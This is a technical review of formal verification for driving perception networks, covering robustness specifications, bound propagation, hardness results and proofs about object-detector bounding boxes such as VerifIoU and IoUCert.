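# Formal verification of automotive perception networks: what has been proven and at what scale

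## What driving perception networks compute and what a proof about them says

Automated vehicles depend on neural networks for perception, which turns camera images and lidar scans into a description of the road, including other vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and free space. A network that handles one image correctly can fail on another that looks the same to a person, and testing checks only a finite number of inputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers developed it for circuits and programs, and researchers have extended it to neural networks over the past decade. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only within a set defined in advance, and only if the network is small enough for the proof to finish.

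### Four kinds of network

An object detector takes an image, an array of height × width × 3 colour values, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, cyclist, stop sign) and a confidence score. Its first and largest part, the backbone, is a stack of convolutional layers that turns pixels into maps of visual features. In many detectors, a neck then combines feature maps of different resolutions. The head turns the features into predictions.

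The head usually predicts boxes by adjusting predefined rectangles. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in common anchor-based designs, such as the SSD and YOLO families. The designers fix a large set of template rectangles, called anchor boxes, spread over the image. For each anchor, the network predicts four offsets, along with class and confidence scores. A fixed formula then combines the offsets with the anchor to give the box's centre, width and height, and converts these into corner coordinates. The formula is nonlinear (in YOLO, the width is the anchor's width times the exponential of an offset), and verifiers work best with linear operations.

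Most of the resulting boxes are junk or duplicates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) drops the boxes with low confidence, keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes every box that overlaps it too heavily, and repeats with what is left. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes a scaled-down YOLOv2 that takes a colour image of only 52 × 52 pixels and outputs 125 × 13 × 13 numbers. These encode five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 candidates with 25 numbers each. NMS runs after the network, as ordinary code, so a proof about the 845 candidates is not yet a proof about the boxes that reach the vehicle's planner. Brückner and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by assuming a single object per image, which reduces NMS to picking the most confident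 box.

A semantic segmentation network takes the same kind of image and assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, pavement, vehicle or sky. It outputs one score per class per pixel, and the highest score gives the label. It uses no anchors or NMS, but a two-megapixel image produces two million labels, with a separate property to prove for each.

A lane estimator takes a forward camera image, or sometimes several consecutive ones, and returns the geometry of the lane. Some designs output the coefficients of a curve, others the sideways position of each marking at fixed distances ahead, and others a pixel mask to which later code fits a curve. With either of the first two, the output is a few real numbers, which makes the lane estimator the simplest of the four to specify.

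A sensor-fusion network typically takes one or more camera images and a lidar point cloud (a list of points in space, each with a reflection strength). A separate backbone processes each sensor's data, a later stage merges the features, and the head usually outputs either a top-down map or three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, size and heading. Verifying such a network requires specifying how the pixels may change, how the points may move, appear or vanish, and whether the images and the point cloud may change at the same time.

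### From layers to a provable statement

Despite these differences, the networks use much the same arithmetic. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and applies an activation function. Convolution is a special case of the matrix step. The standard activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and it then returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. If we know which ReLUs are active, we can reduce the whole network to a single linear function, whose properties are easy to prove. Verification is difficult because the set of active ReLUs changes from input to input.

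The natural specification, that the network recognises pedestrians, is out of reach. Bollig makes the point with dogs: to verify that a classifier recognises them, one would need a precise mathematical definition of which pixel arrays show a dog, and anybody who had that definition would hardly need the network. What one can write down is robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the answer. With x for the recorded input, S(x) for the perturbation set around it, f for the network and P for the desired property of the output, the statement to prove is:

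for every x′ in S(x), P(f(x′)) holds.

For a traffic-sign classifier, P might be "the stop-sign score exceeds every other score". Verifiers usually work with a single number, so *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) poses the problem as showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the set. Here f(x) could be the stop-sign score minus the speed-limit score, and each other class needs its own inequality. Boxes, masks and lanes need more complex versions of P.

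Each proof covers only a set of inputs around one recorded image. A thousand images therefore require a thousand proofs, and a new frame from the road will almost never lie inside any of the thousand sets. If P only requires that the output stay the same, a network that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost can still be proven robust. Careful formulations avoid this by comparing the output with a human-drawn label.

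### Measuring a perturbation

An ordinary camera image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level. Most networks receive these values divided by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and a step of one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Papers differ in which scale they quote. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, one image benchmark has a radius of 1/255, while a traffic-sign benchmark has radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The traffic-sign radii are in grey levels, so the largest is 15/255, or about 0.06, on the 0-to-1 scale.

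Most proofs limit changes to the image using one of two norms. An L-infinity radius ε allows every colour value to change by up to ε, independently of the rest. An L2 radius ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. The two radii are hard to compare without knowing the image size. The 52 × 52 colour image above has 8,112 values. An L2 radius of 0.25 lets an adversary change one of those values by about 64 grey levels, or all of them by about 0.7 of a grey level each. An L-infinity radius of 1/255 lets all 8,112 change by a full grey level, which is an L2 distance of about 0.35.

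The perturbation set can also be defined without either norm. If all pixels brighten by the same unknown amount, the set's effective input dimension is 1 instead of 8,112, because only that amount varies. Proofs over such sets often take far less computation, but the guarantee is correspondingly narrower because it excludes any change in which two pixels change by different amounts.

### Bounding the output

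Because a perturbation set contains infinitely many images, most verifiers use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could take over the set. If the lower bound on the final margin is positive, the property holds for the whole set.

The crudest version computes an interval for each neuron. It is fast and sound, but it loses track of how neurons depend on one another. For example, if x ranges over [0, 1] and a network computes ReLU(x) in two neurons and subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1] for the difference, because it allows one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1. Real networks contain thousands of similar partial cancellations, and the error compounds with depth.

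Linear relaxation avoids much of this by bounding each neuron above and below with linear expressions in the input instead of an interval. In the example, every x is non-negative, so ReLU(x) is exactly x, and x − x gives 0. The method has to approximate only where a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input z ranges from some l below zero to some u above it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual construction, in which the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz, where the slope α is any number from 0 to 1. The area between the two lines and the true ReLU is the relaxation error.

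The error appears when the example is widened to x in [−1, 1]. The upper line is then (x + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the lower line is x/2 and the difference between the two neurons lies in [−1/2, 1/2], which is half the width of the interval answer but still not 0. Other slopes give looser bounds here, which is why modern tools tune α by gradient descent.

Taking the worst value of a linear bound over the perturbation set turns the bound into a number. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this step needs no search for norm balls. If the linear lower bound is w·x′ + b and the set is an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x, the minimum is w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). For an L2 ball, the sum in parentheses is replaced by √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Both sums have one term per input value, so a camera image produces a great many terms.

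A related family of methods computes a reachable set, the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) represents infinitely many images as one anchor image plus weighted combinations of others, with linear limits on the weights. Convolution maps such a set exactly onto another of the same kind. ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) do not. In max pooling, for example, the largest pixel in a patch may depend on the perturbation. One can then split the set into one piece for each pixel that could be largest, or cover all the pieces with a single larger set. Splitting is exact, but the number of pieces can grow quickly. For 2 × 2 pooling with a single-channel output of only 2 × 2 pixels, the worst case is 4⁴ = 256 pieces.

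Branch and bound is the systematic form of splitting. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it has no relaxation error. In the example, one split is enough because the difference is x − x for x ≥ 0 and 0 − 0 for x ≤ 0, which gives the exact answer of 0. Larger networks need many splits, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the result as a search tree that grows exponentially unless good bounds prune it. A verifier may also split the input range. Brückner and colleagues observe that this works well when the input dimension is low, whereas splitting neurons suits high-dimensional problems such as free pixel changes.

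### Four kinds of guarantee

Results in this field look alike in an abstract and differ a good deal in what they license one to claim.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) requires a sound and complete verifier either to produce an input that violates the specification or to prove that none exists. Such a proof means that no image in the specified set violates the property, whether the image arises by chance or by design. However, completeness guarantees an answer only when the verifier has unlimited time. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per problem, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems undecided. Those problems used small photographs unrelated to driving.

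Soundness guarantees also have limits. The theorems mostly assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in floating point, and verifiers have bugs. Of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, eight returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

When a sound but incomplete method succeeds, its proof is as strong as one from a complete method. But bound propagation without branching, for example, returns "unknown" whenever its bounds are too loose, and that result is not evidence against the network. If such a method certifies 60% of the images in a test set, at least 60% of them are robust, and possibly all.

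A statistical guarantee covers nearly every perturbation instead of every one. It comes from running the original network on random perturbations and inferring how common failures can be. If 6,905 independent draws all pass, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.1% of draws from that distribution would fail. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network, so the method can be used on detectors that no exact verifier can handle. But the guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution, and an attacker may easily find failures that random noise almost never hits. *BaB-prob* (2025) also distinguishes properties that hold with high probability from those that hold for all inputs, though it bounds the probability by branching and not by sampling alone.

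Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee only for a new predictor built from the original network. This predictor runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority answer, or the median for box coordinates. A theorem guarantees that the predictor's answer stays stable under every perturbation within some radius. In practice, sampling only estimates the majority, so the guarantee also carries a confidence level. It does not cover a vehicle that runs the original network once per frame. To get the guarantee, the vehicle has to run the network many times per frame.

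### Why exact verification is hard, and how much that matters

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

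The proof that verification is NP-complete has two parts. First, the problem is in NP because fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network linear. Given that list for a violating input, a linear program can confirm the violation in polynomial time. Without the list, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to try for n ReLUs. Second, the problem is as hard as any in NP because a network can imitate a logical formula, with small groups of neurons acting as AND, OR and NOT. The network can reach a target output exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve the satisfiability problem fast. Sälzer and Lange show that one layer is enough to make the problem this hard.

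Finding a violation is the NP-complete problem. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows to be coNP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. A network with ℓ layers of at most n neurons and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, so the exponent grows with both depth and input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case than going through all the pieces. Even if the perturbation set is reduced to one free number, the problem stays NP-hard if the number of layers may grow.

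The hardness proof concerns the worst case and sets no size limit on any particular network. Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, yet they proved several properties because most ReLUs did not need a case split. A ReLU needs no split if it stays active, or stays inactive, over the whole perturbation set, so small sets are usually much easier to verify than large ones. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. They also report that four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes random logical formulas of at most 100 variables, using the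 same construction as the hardness proof.

Those networks have few inputs (ACAS Xu has five), so the results do not carry over to camera images. Hard cases can also persist after small random changes to the weights. Soltanalian proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The theorem concerns starting networks chosen by an adversary, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

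## Stating a correct detection, segmentation or lane as a provable property

For an image classifier with ten classes, the property P consists of nine inequalities, one for each wrong class. Stating "the pedestrian is detected" as a property requires choices that don't arise for a classifier: how closely a box must fit the pedestrian, which of several hundred candidate boxes must fit, whether the test comes before or after non-maximum suppression (NMS), and whether an extra box on empty road is an error. These choices vary between papers, so "robust detector" can mean different things in different papers.

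### Overlap as a number

The usual measure of fit is intersection over union. For a predicted box B and a ground-truth box G, normally drawn by a human annotator,

IoU(B, G) = area(B ∩ G) / (area(B) + area(G) − area(B ∩ G)).

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two boxes with areas 6 and 9 that share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. A detection counts as correct when the IoU reaches a threshold t, often 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is loose, since a box over exactly the left half of a lorry meets it.

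The IoU formula contains a division, which most verifiers do not support. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, avoid the division by testing whether area(B ∩ G) − t · area(B ∪ G) is positive, which is equivalent to IoU > t. The areas are still products of widths and heights that vary with the image, so the condition needs its own bounding methods.

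### Four detector properties

The raw-box property, the loosest condition in use, applies only to the network's output before NMS. As Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's YOLO benchmark, the property holds if every image in the perturbation set has at least one candidate box that predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. Their description includes no overlap threshold, and different boxes may satisfy the property for different perturbed images.

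The property is awkward to write when any of the 845 candidate boxes may detect the object. A counterexample must make all 845 fail, and with 20 classes each can fail in 20 ways, because either its confidence is too low or one of the 19 wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one. Competition specifications are lists of alternative cases, and fully expanding the property into that form would produce 20⁸⁴⁵ of them. Fixing the box in advance gives a stricter property that needs only 20 inequalities. *ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) used this version for a detector on underwater sonar images, requiring the chosen box to keep its confidence above the threshold and its correct class to score highest. It searched for violations but did not attempt a proof, because the network was too large.

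Cohen and colleagues, working at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, put the position of the box into the property. Their top-box property requires that, over the whole perturbation set, the highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least t with the ground truth:

min over x′ in S(x) of IoU(B_top(x′), G) ≥ t.

Brückner and colleagues show a violation on a YOLOv3 runway detector, where a perturbation reduces the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11. The images in Cohen's study contain one runway and the detector has one class, so the condition includes neither the class nor a minimum confidence. A top box with a confidence of 0.05 would satisfy the condition, although NMS would normally discard it.

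Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, state the condition on the boxes that the vehicle's other software receives. An object has not disappeared if at least one box that survives NMS has the right class and an IoU of at least t with the ground truth. The strict form of this no-disappearance property is:

for every x′ in S(x), some B in NMS(f(x′)) has class(B) = class(G) and IoU(B, G) ≥ t.

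Liu and colleagues prove a statistical form of it and check the NMS step by optimisation over estimated output ranges.

Unlike these conditions, the no-false-box property is violated when the network reports a pedestrian who isn't there, an error that can make the car brake. Elboher and colleagues' definition requires every reported box to match a labelled object in class and overlap, and allows no more boxes than objects.

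Only some of the four properties imply others. No-disappearance implies the raw-box property if both use the same confidence threshold, because NMS only passes on raw boxes above that threshold. The top-box property as published implies neither, but it implies both if it also requires the right class and a sufficient confidence, because NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box. This stronger version is the strictest of the three for an image with one object. It is of little use on a street with twelve road users, because the top box belongs to only one of them. The no-false-box property is independent of the other three, and a detector that never reports anything satisfies it. Correct detection of a whole scene therefore requires both no-disappearance for every labelled object and no false boxes.

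Even that leaves room for error in crowds, because the boxes of two pedestrians side by side can overlap so heavily that one predicted box between them exceeds an IoU of 0.5 with both. Elboher and colleagues therefore also require at least as many predicted boxes as objects, but a stray box on a hedge could satisfy that count unless the no-false-box property holds too. Their experiments avoid the problem by assuming one object and one predicted box, so missing the object and reporting a false one are the same event.

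A detector can satisfy the raw-box property and still miss the pedestrian if two scores swap. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide. Candidates A and B are the same size as the true box but sit 8 and 20 pixels to its right, so their IoUs with it are 32/48 (0.67) and 20/60 (0.33). The IoU between A and B is 28/52 (0.54). On the recorded image, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so NMS with an overlap limit of 0.5 keeps A and deletes B. If a perturbation swaps the scores, NMS keeps B and deletes A, and the remaining box overlaps the true box too little to count as a detection. The raw-box property still holds because both candidates are labelled "pedestrian" with a confidence of at least 0.6 throughout.

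Liu and colleagues rule out this pattern with a condition on pairs of boxes. A well-placed box is safe if no other box of the same class can miss the object while also scoring at least as high and overlapping the well-placed box enough to delete it. With 845 candidate boxes, there are 713,180 ordered pairs to consider.

### Segmentation masks

In segmentation, a pixel is robust if its predicted class stays the same for every image in the perturbation set. A stricter definition requires that class to match the human label. With 19 classes, either definition takes 18 comparisons per pixel. A 1024 × 2048 image has 2,097,152 pixels and so needs 37,748,736 comparisons, whereas the ten-class classifier needs nine. If a verifier stored one linear bound per comparison, with a coefficient for each of the image's roughly 6.3 million colour values, it would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ coefficients. Processing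 them in batches would save memory, but the verifier would still have to compute them all.

Proving that all two million pixels are robust is rarely realistic, so a natural summary is the share of robust pixels. This share is a poor measure of robustness for small objects. A pedestrian who fills 30 × 70 pixels takes up 0.1% of the image, so a network with 99.9% robust pixels could still miss that pedestrian entirely.

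Worst-case IoU is more informative because it treats each class separately. For the class "cyclist", it is the smallest overlap, over all perturbed images, between the pixels that the network labels as cyclist and the pixels that the annotator did. A verifier can bound it from the results for single pixels. Let g be the number of true cyclist pixels, a the number of those proven to keep the label, and b the number of other pixels that the proof cannot stop from becoming "cyclist". Then

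worst-case IoU ≥ a / (g + b).

With g = 1,000, a = 900 and b = 200, the bound is 0.75. The true value may be higher, because the formula assumes one perturbation can flip all the doubtful pixels at once.

### Lane geometry

A lane estimator that outputs curve coefficients allows the shortest specification. Let the sideways position of a lane marking at distance s ahead be

y(s) = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³.

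Here c₀ is the marking's lateral offset from the vehicle, c₁ is approximately its heading relative to the vehicle in radians, and c₂ is about half its curvature near the vehicle. A natural property is that each coefficient stays within a tolerance δᵢ of its true value, which takes eight linear inequalities, fewer than for the ten-class classifier.

Tolerances on coefficients are easy to misjudge because the errors grow with distance. With tolerances of 0.1 m for the offset, 0.01 for the heading (about 0.6 degrees) and 0.0005 per metre for c₂, and with the cubic term exact, the marking may be off by 0.1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.85 m at 50 m, more than half the width of a 3.5 m lane. Bounding y(s) directly at a few distances is safer. For a fixed s, y(s) is a linear combination of the coefficients, so each distance adds only two linear inequalities.

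None of the thirty benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list specifies a lane. The nearest concerns an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. A generator network turns the aircraft's sideways position and heading error into an image, which a controller network takes as input. The property requires the controller's output to stay within a band around a linear function of the position and heading error, so it constrains the steering and not the estimate of where the line is. In another benchmark, which is closer in form, a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network must predict that distance to within a tolerance. A lane specification could have the same structure, with lateral offset in place of distance.

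### When the ground truth moves

Most of these properties compare every perturbed image with one fixed label. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that their perturbations do not affect the position of the ground-truth box. This assumption is reasonable for the noise, brightness and contrast changes they tested, because none of these moves anything in the image.

A fixed ground truth becomes wrong once the camera moves. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sideways rotation of 0.1 degrees shifts a distant object near the centre of the image by about 3.5 pixels. If the object's box is 20 pixels wide, its old and new positions have an IoU of 0.70. At 0.3 degrees the shift is about 10.5 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.31, so a perfect detector would violate a property with an IoU threshold of t = 0.5. The competition's camera-motion benchmark, which classifies indoor objects, uses rotations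 of around 0.00025 degrees. With the same lens, these would shift the object by less than a hundredth of a pixel, so a fixed label causes no problem. Lane estimates are more sensitive because the correct heading changes by the full angle of the rotation. For such perturbations, the property has to compare the output with a ground truth that moves with the camera.

Pixel noise can also change what an image shows. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk differs from the background by four grey levels. An L-infinity radius of two grey levels lets an adversary raise the darker values by two and lower the brighter ones by two, which erases the pedestrian. A network proven robust at that radius would still report a pedestrian in an image that no longer contains one. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) raise the general problem that, for image classifiers, a counterexample can meet the written specification even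 though a domain expert would not accept it as genuine.

### What a local property leaves open

A proof that a network's output stays the same does not show that the output was correct to begin with. Aubard and colleagues, for instance, test the boxes that their detector predicts on the clean image, so they never test objects that the detector misses in that image.

For small detectors, errors on unperturbed images can matter as much as perturbations. Elboher and colleagues report that their traffic-sign detector classifies 83.2% of signs correctly, so correct classification cannot be proven for roughly one sign in six. Their runway detector has a mean IoU of 0.52 on unperturbed images, so with a threshold of 0.5, many images leave little or no margin for perturbation.

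A set of local proofs also does not cover other images. Cohen and colleagues used 40 synthetic runway images from one airport, all in clear weather. If all 40 had passed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 93% of images drawn the same way would pass. Claims about fog, night or another airport would need new evidence.

### VNN-LIB and what it can express

Most verifiers read the property from a VNN-LIB text file and the network from a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so a verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the query.

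Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no precise grammar. Benchmark designers worked around its limits by changing the network. In the taxiing benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its theory.

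The new version supports several inputs and outputs, so a query about a fusion network can constrain the image and the point cloud separately. A query can also refer to hidden layers and declare two copies of one network, or two networks with the same structure and different weights. An engineer can then check whether a compressed detector agrees with the original over a perturbation set, and the tool can reuse bounds between the two. Each query must declare its number types. The type "real" explicitly allows a tool to ignore floating-point rounding, so anyone who uses it accepts that the answer may be unsound for the deployed network.

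Ladner and colleagues say version 2.0 handles nonlinear operations, whereas Roy and colleagues describe its arithmetic as the same as in 1.0: addition, subtraction and multiplication. The grammar has no division, minimum, maximum or quantifiers such as "for some box". IoU > t can still be written without them, because the overlap's width and height are each the smallest of four differences between box edges. The condition becomes 16 polynomial inequalities, one for each pairing of a width difference with a height difference, plus eight that keep the differences positive. Elboher and colleagues instead append the IoU calculation to the network as extra layers, which reduces the property to one output being positive.

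NMS is harder to express in a query because the boxes it deletes depend on the order of their scores. A query has to list the possible cases, use a sufficient condition such as Liu's pairwise one, or rely on a network file that already includes NMS. In the 2026 competition, all 24 main-track benchmarks, including the YOLO one, came in both versions of the format, and tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support.

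## Proofs for bounding boxes, from Airbus's runway detector to SSD and YOLOv3

The first sound proofs about the position of a detected box were for networks that output a single box. By March 2026, such proofs also covered small versions of SSD and YOLOv3. Most of the experiments used runway images, and the only road data were pictures of single traffic signs.

### Exact bounds on the overlap

VerifIoU, a method Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, first runs an existing bound-propagation tool to find a range for each of the four box coordinates over the perturbation set. It then converts the four ranges into a range for the IoU with the ground truth. If the lower end of that range is at least t, the top-box property holds for the whole set.

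Plain interval arithmetic can do the conversion, but the bound it gives is loose. Suppose the ground truth is the square with corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The predicted box matches it on the recorded image, and a perturbation can move each of the four coordinates by up to 1. The area of the predicted box then lies between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144, and its overlap with the ground truth lies between 64 and 100. Interval arithmetic divides the smallest overlap by the largest union, 144 + 100 − 64 = 180, and returns 64/180, or about 0.36. No box in the set has an IoU that low, because the overlap is 64 only if the box shrinks on all sides and the area is 144 only if it grows on all sides.

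VerifIoU gets rid of this contradiction by using a fact about IoU. While the two boxes overlap, moving any edge of the predicted box away from the matching edge of the truth lowers the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, the 8 × 8 box has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, the 12 × 12 box has 100/144 = 0.69, and the other fourteen fall in between. The exact bound is 0.64, which proves a threshold of 0.5, while the interval bound of 0.36 does not. (If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, VerifIoU returns 0.)

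The paper's printed formula for the interval method adds the overlap when computing the union, where it should subtract it. This is probably a misprint. With the plus sign, the example would give 64/344, or 0.19, so if the code had the same error, the comparison below would overstate the exact bound's advantage.

The two test networks are very simple detectors. One locates a handwritten digit on a black 90 × 90 image, using two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other locates a runway in a 256 × 256 colour image, using three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Both output only the four coordinates of one box, with no anchors, classes, confidence scores or NMS. The layer sizes of the runway network imply about 16.9 million parameters, 16.8 million of them in a single fully connected layer.

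Cohen's team tested white noise (an L-infinity ball), brightness (the same amount added to every pixel) and contrast (every pixel multiplied by the same factor). They report certified box accuracy, the share of images for which the method proves an IoU of at least 0.5. The runway results below use CROWN, a tool that propagates linear bounds, for the first step.

| Perturbation of runway images | Limit | Proven with interval arithmetic | Proven with exact bound |
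|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The study lists 40 runway images, though the percentages for white noise and brightness match a total of 36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest white-noise limit in the table is a tenth of a grey level. The digit network has a similar limit. All its boxes are provably stable at 0.0002, but only 7.7% are at 0.0006.

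The choice of tool for the first step matters just as much. With plain interval propagation through the network, the method proved no boxes. With CROWN-IBP, which mixes intervals with linear bounds and needs less computation than full CROWN, the exact IoU step proved 8.3% of runway boxes at a white-noise limit of 0.0004, compared with 97.2% for full CROWN. The IoU step takes a negligible share of the time.

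On a simulated landing approach with a brightness limit of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU also fell as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. Distant objects have smaller boxes, and the same edge error in pixels reduces IoU more for a small box. A vehicle's detector would have the same problem with a distant pedestrian.

### Overlap as extra layers, and reachable sets

VerifIoU is incomplete and cannot refute a property. Elboher and colleagues wanted to both prove and refute properties, so they added the IoU condition to the network as extra layers and ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, on the result. For detectors that also predict a class, their algorithm runs separate queries on the overlap and the class, doubling the time limit until it can decide the combined property.

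They reused Cohen's architecture with an added classification head and trained one detector for runways, with 16.9 million parameters, and two for digits and German traffic signs, with about 2.0 million each. Their main experiments covered 100 images per dataset at 17 perturbation sizes, and every pixel could change independently.

In a separate comparison with VerifIoU, the paper reports that the new method solved about 70% more queries. The lead comes from counterexamples. On the digit data, the new method proved 183 queries and refuted 240, while VerifIoU's exact bound with CROWN-IBP proved 240 and refuted none. On the runway data, the new method proved 135 and VerifIoU proved 263. (The text gives 434 solved runway queries, but the table adds up to 394. Even if all 40 missing queries were proofs, VerifIoU would still have proven far more.) The new method was also slower, averaging 2.7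 seconds per digit query and 1.6 seconds per runway query, compared with about 0.01 seconds for VerifIoU.

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, but it proved less than the incomplete VerifIoU, probably in part because the queries had a five-minute limit. It also has to bound each maximum, minimum and product in the added layers, whereas VerifIoU calculates the exact IoU range in one step. Brückner and colleagues likewise blame loose bounds on such operations. The comparison left out VerifIoU's best setting, full CROWN, which did not support the perturbation sizes in the experiment.

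The traffic-sign results depend strongly on the IoU threshold. At a perturbation limit of 0.0001, Elboher's team proved robustness for all 100 images at a threshold of 0.5, but for 84 at 0.6 and only 55 at 0.7. At a limit of 0.01, the number of counterexamples rose from 4 to 28 to 58 across the same thresholds. The detector's mean IoU on unperturbed test images is 0.73, so many images have almost no margin at a threshold of 0.7. The images measure 64 × 64 pixels and contain one sign each, which makes the task much easier than finding signs in a street scene.

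Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza tried reachable sets instead. Chowdhury presented the work at the neural-network conference ICANN in 2025, according to *Publication Lounge* (2025), a news page of their institute, IIITB in Bangalore. According to Brückner and colleagues, the work is based on the ImageStars of Tran and colleagues and was tested on toy models without anchors or multi-scale heads.

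In principle, a reachable set can preserve dependencies between coordinates that are lost when each of the four has its own range. Suppose the perturbation in the earlier example could only shift the whole box, by up to 1 horizontally and 1 vertically. The left and right edges would then move together, and the lowest possible IoU would be 81/119, or 0.68. VerifIoU would still return 0.64, because it allows the left edge to move right while the right edge moves left.

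### How IoUCert handles anchor boxes

The networks above output corner coordinates directly, whereas SSD and YOLO output offsets from anchor boxes. Brückner and colleagues designed their IoUCert method for these detectors. It works on images with one object and runs inside Venus, an existing branch-and-bound verifier.

Venus first computes a range for every offset and score that the network outputs. The formulas for a box's centre and size always increase with the offset, even though the width formula contains an exponential in SSD and a squared sigmoid in YOLOv3. IoUCert can therefore convert a range of offsets exactly into a range of centres or widths, without approximating the formulas with straight lines.

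The next conversion, from centre and width to left and right edges, is where VerifIoU would lose precision. IoUCert inverts the map and writes the known ranges as conditions on the edges:

2c_min ≤ left + right ≤ 2c_max,

w_min ≤ right − left ≤ w_max.

Here c is the horizontal centre and w is the width. The vertical direction has two conditions of the same form, and IoUCert then looks for the lowest IoU among the boxes that meet all four conditions.

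In the running example, suppose the centre can move by 0.5 in each direction, and the width and height can each change by 1. Every edge can then move by up to 1, so VerifIoU's bound is again 0.64. But the box can never be narrower or shorter than 9, and the lowest IoU of any permitted box is 0.81.

To find that minimum, IoUCert checks a fixed list of points. If the positions of the left and right edges are the two axes of a plane, the permitted boxes form a rectangle turned by 45 degrees. The IoU provably takes its extreme values at one of 13 points in this plane. Four are the rectangle's corners, eight are places where its sides can cross the edge positions of the ground truth, and one is the ground truth itself. The top and bottom edges give another 13 points, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 combinations, regardless of the network's size. IoUCert discards those that break a condition or do not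 form a valid box, and computes the IoU of the rest.

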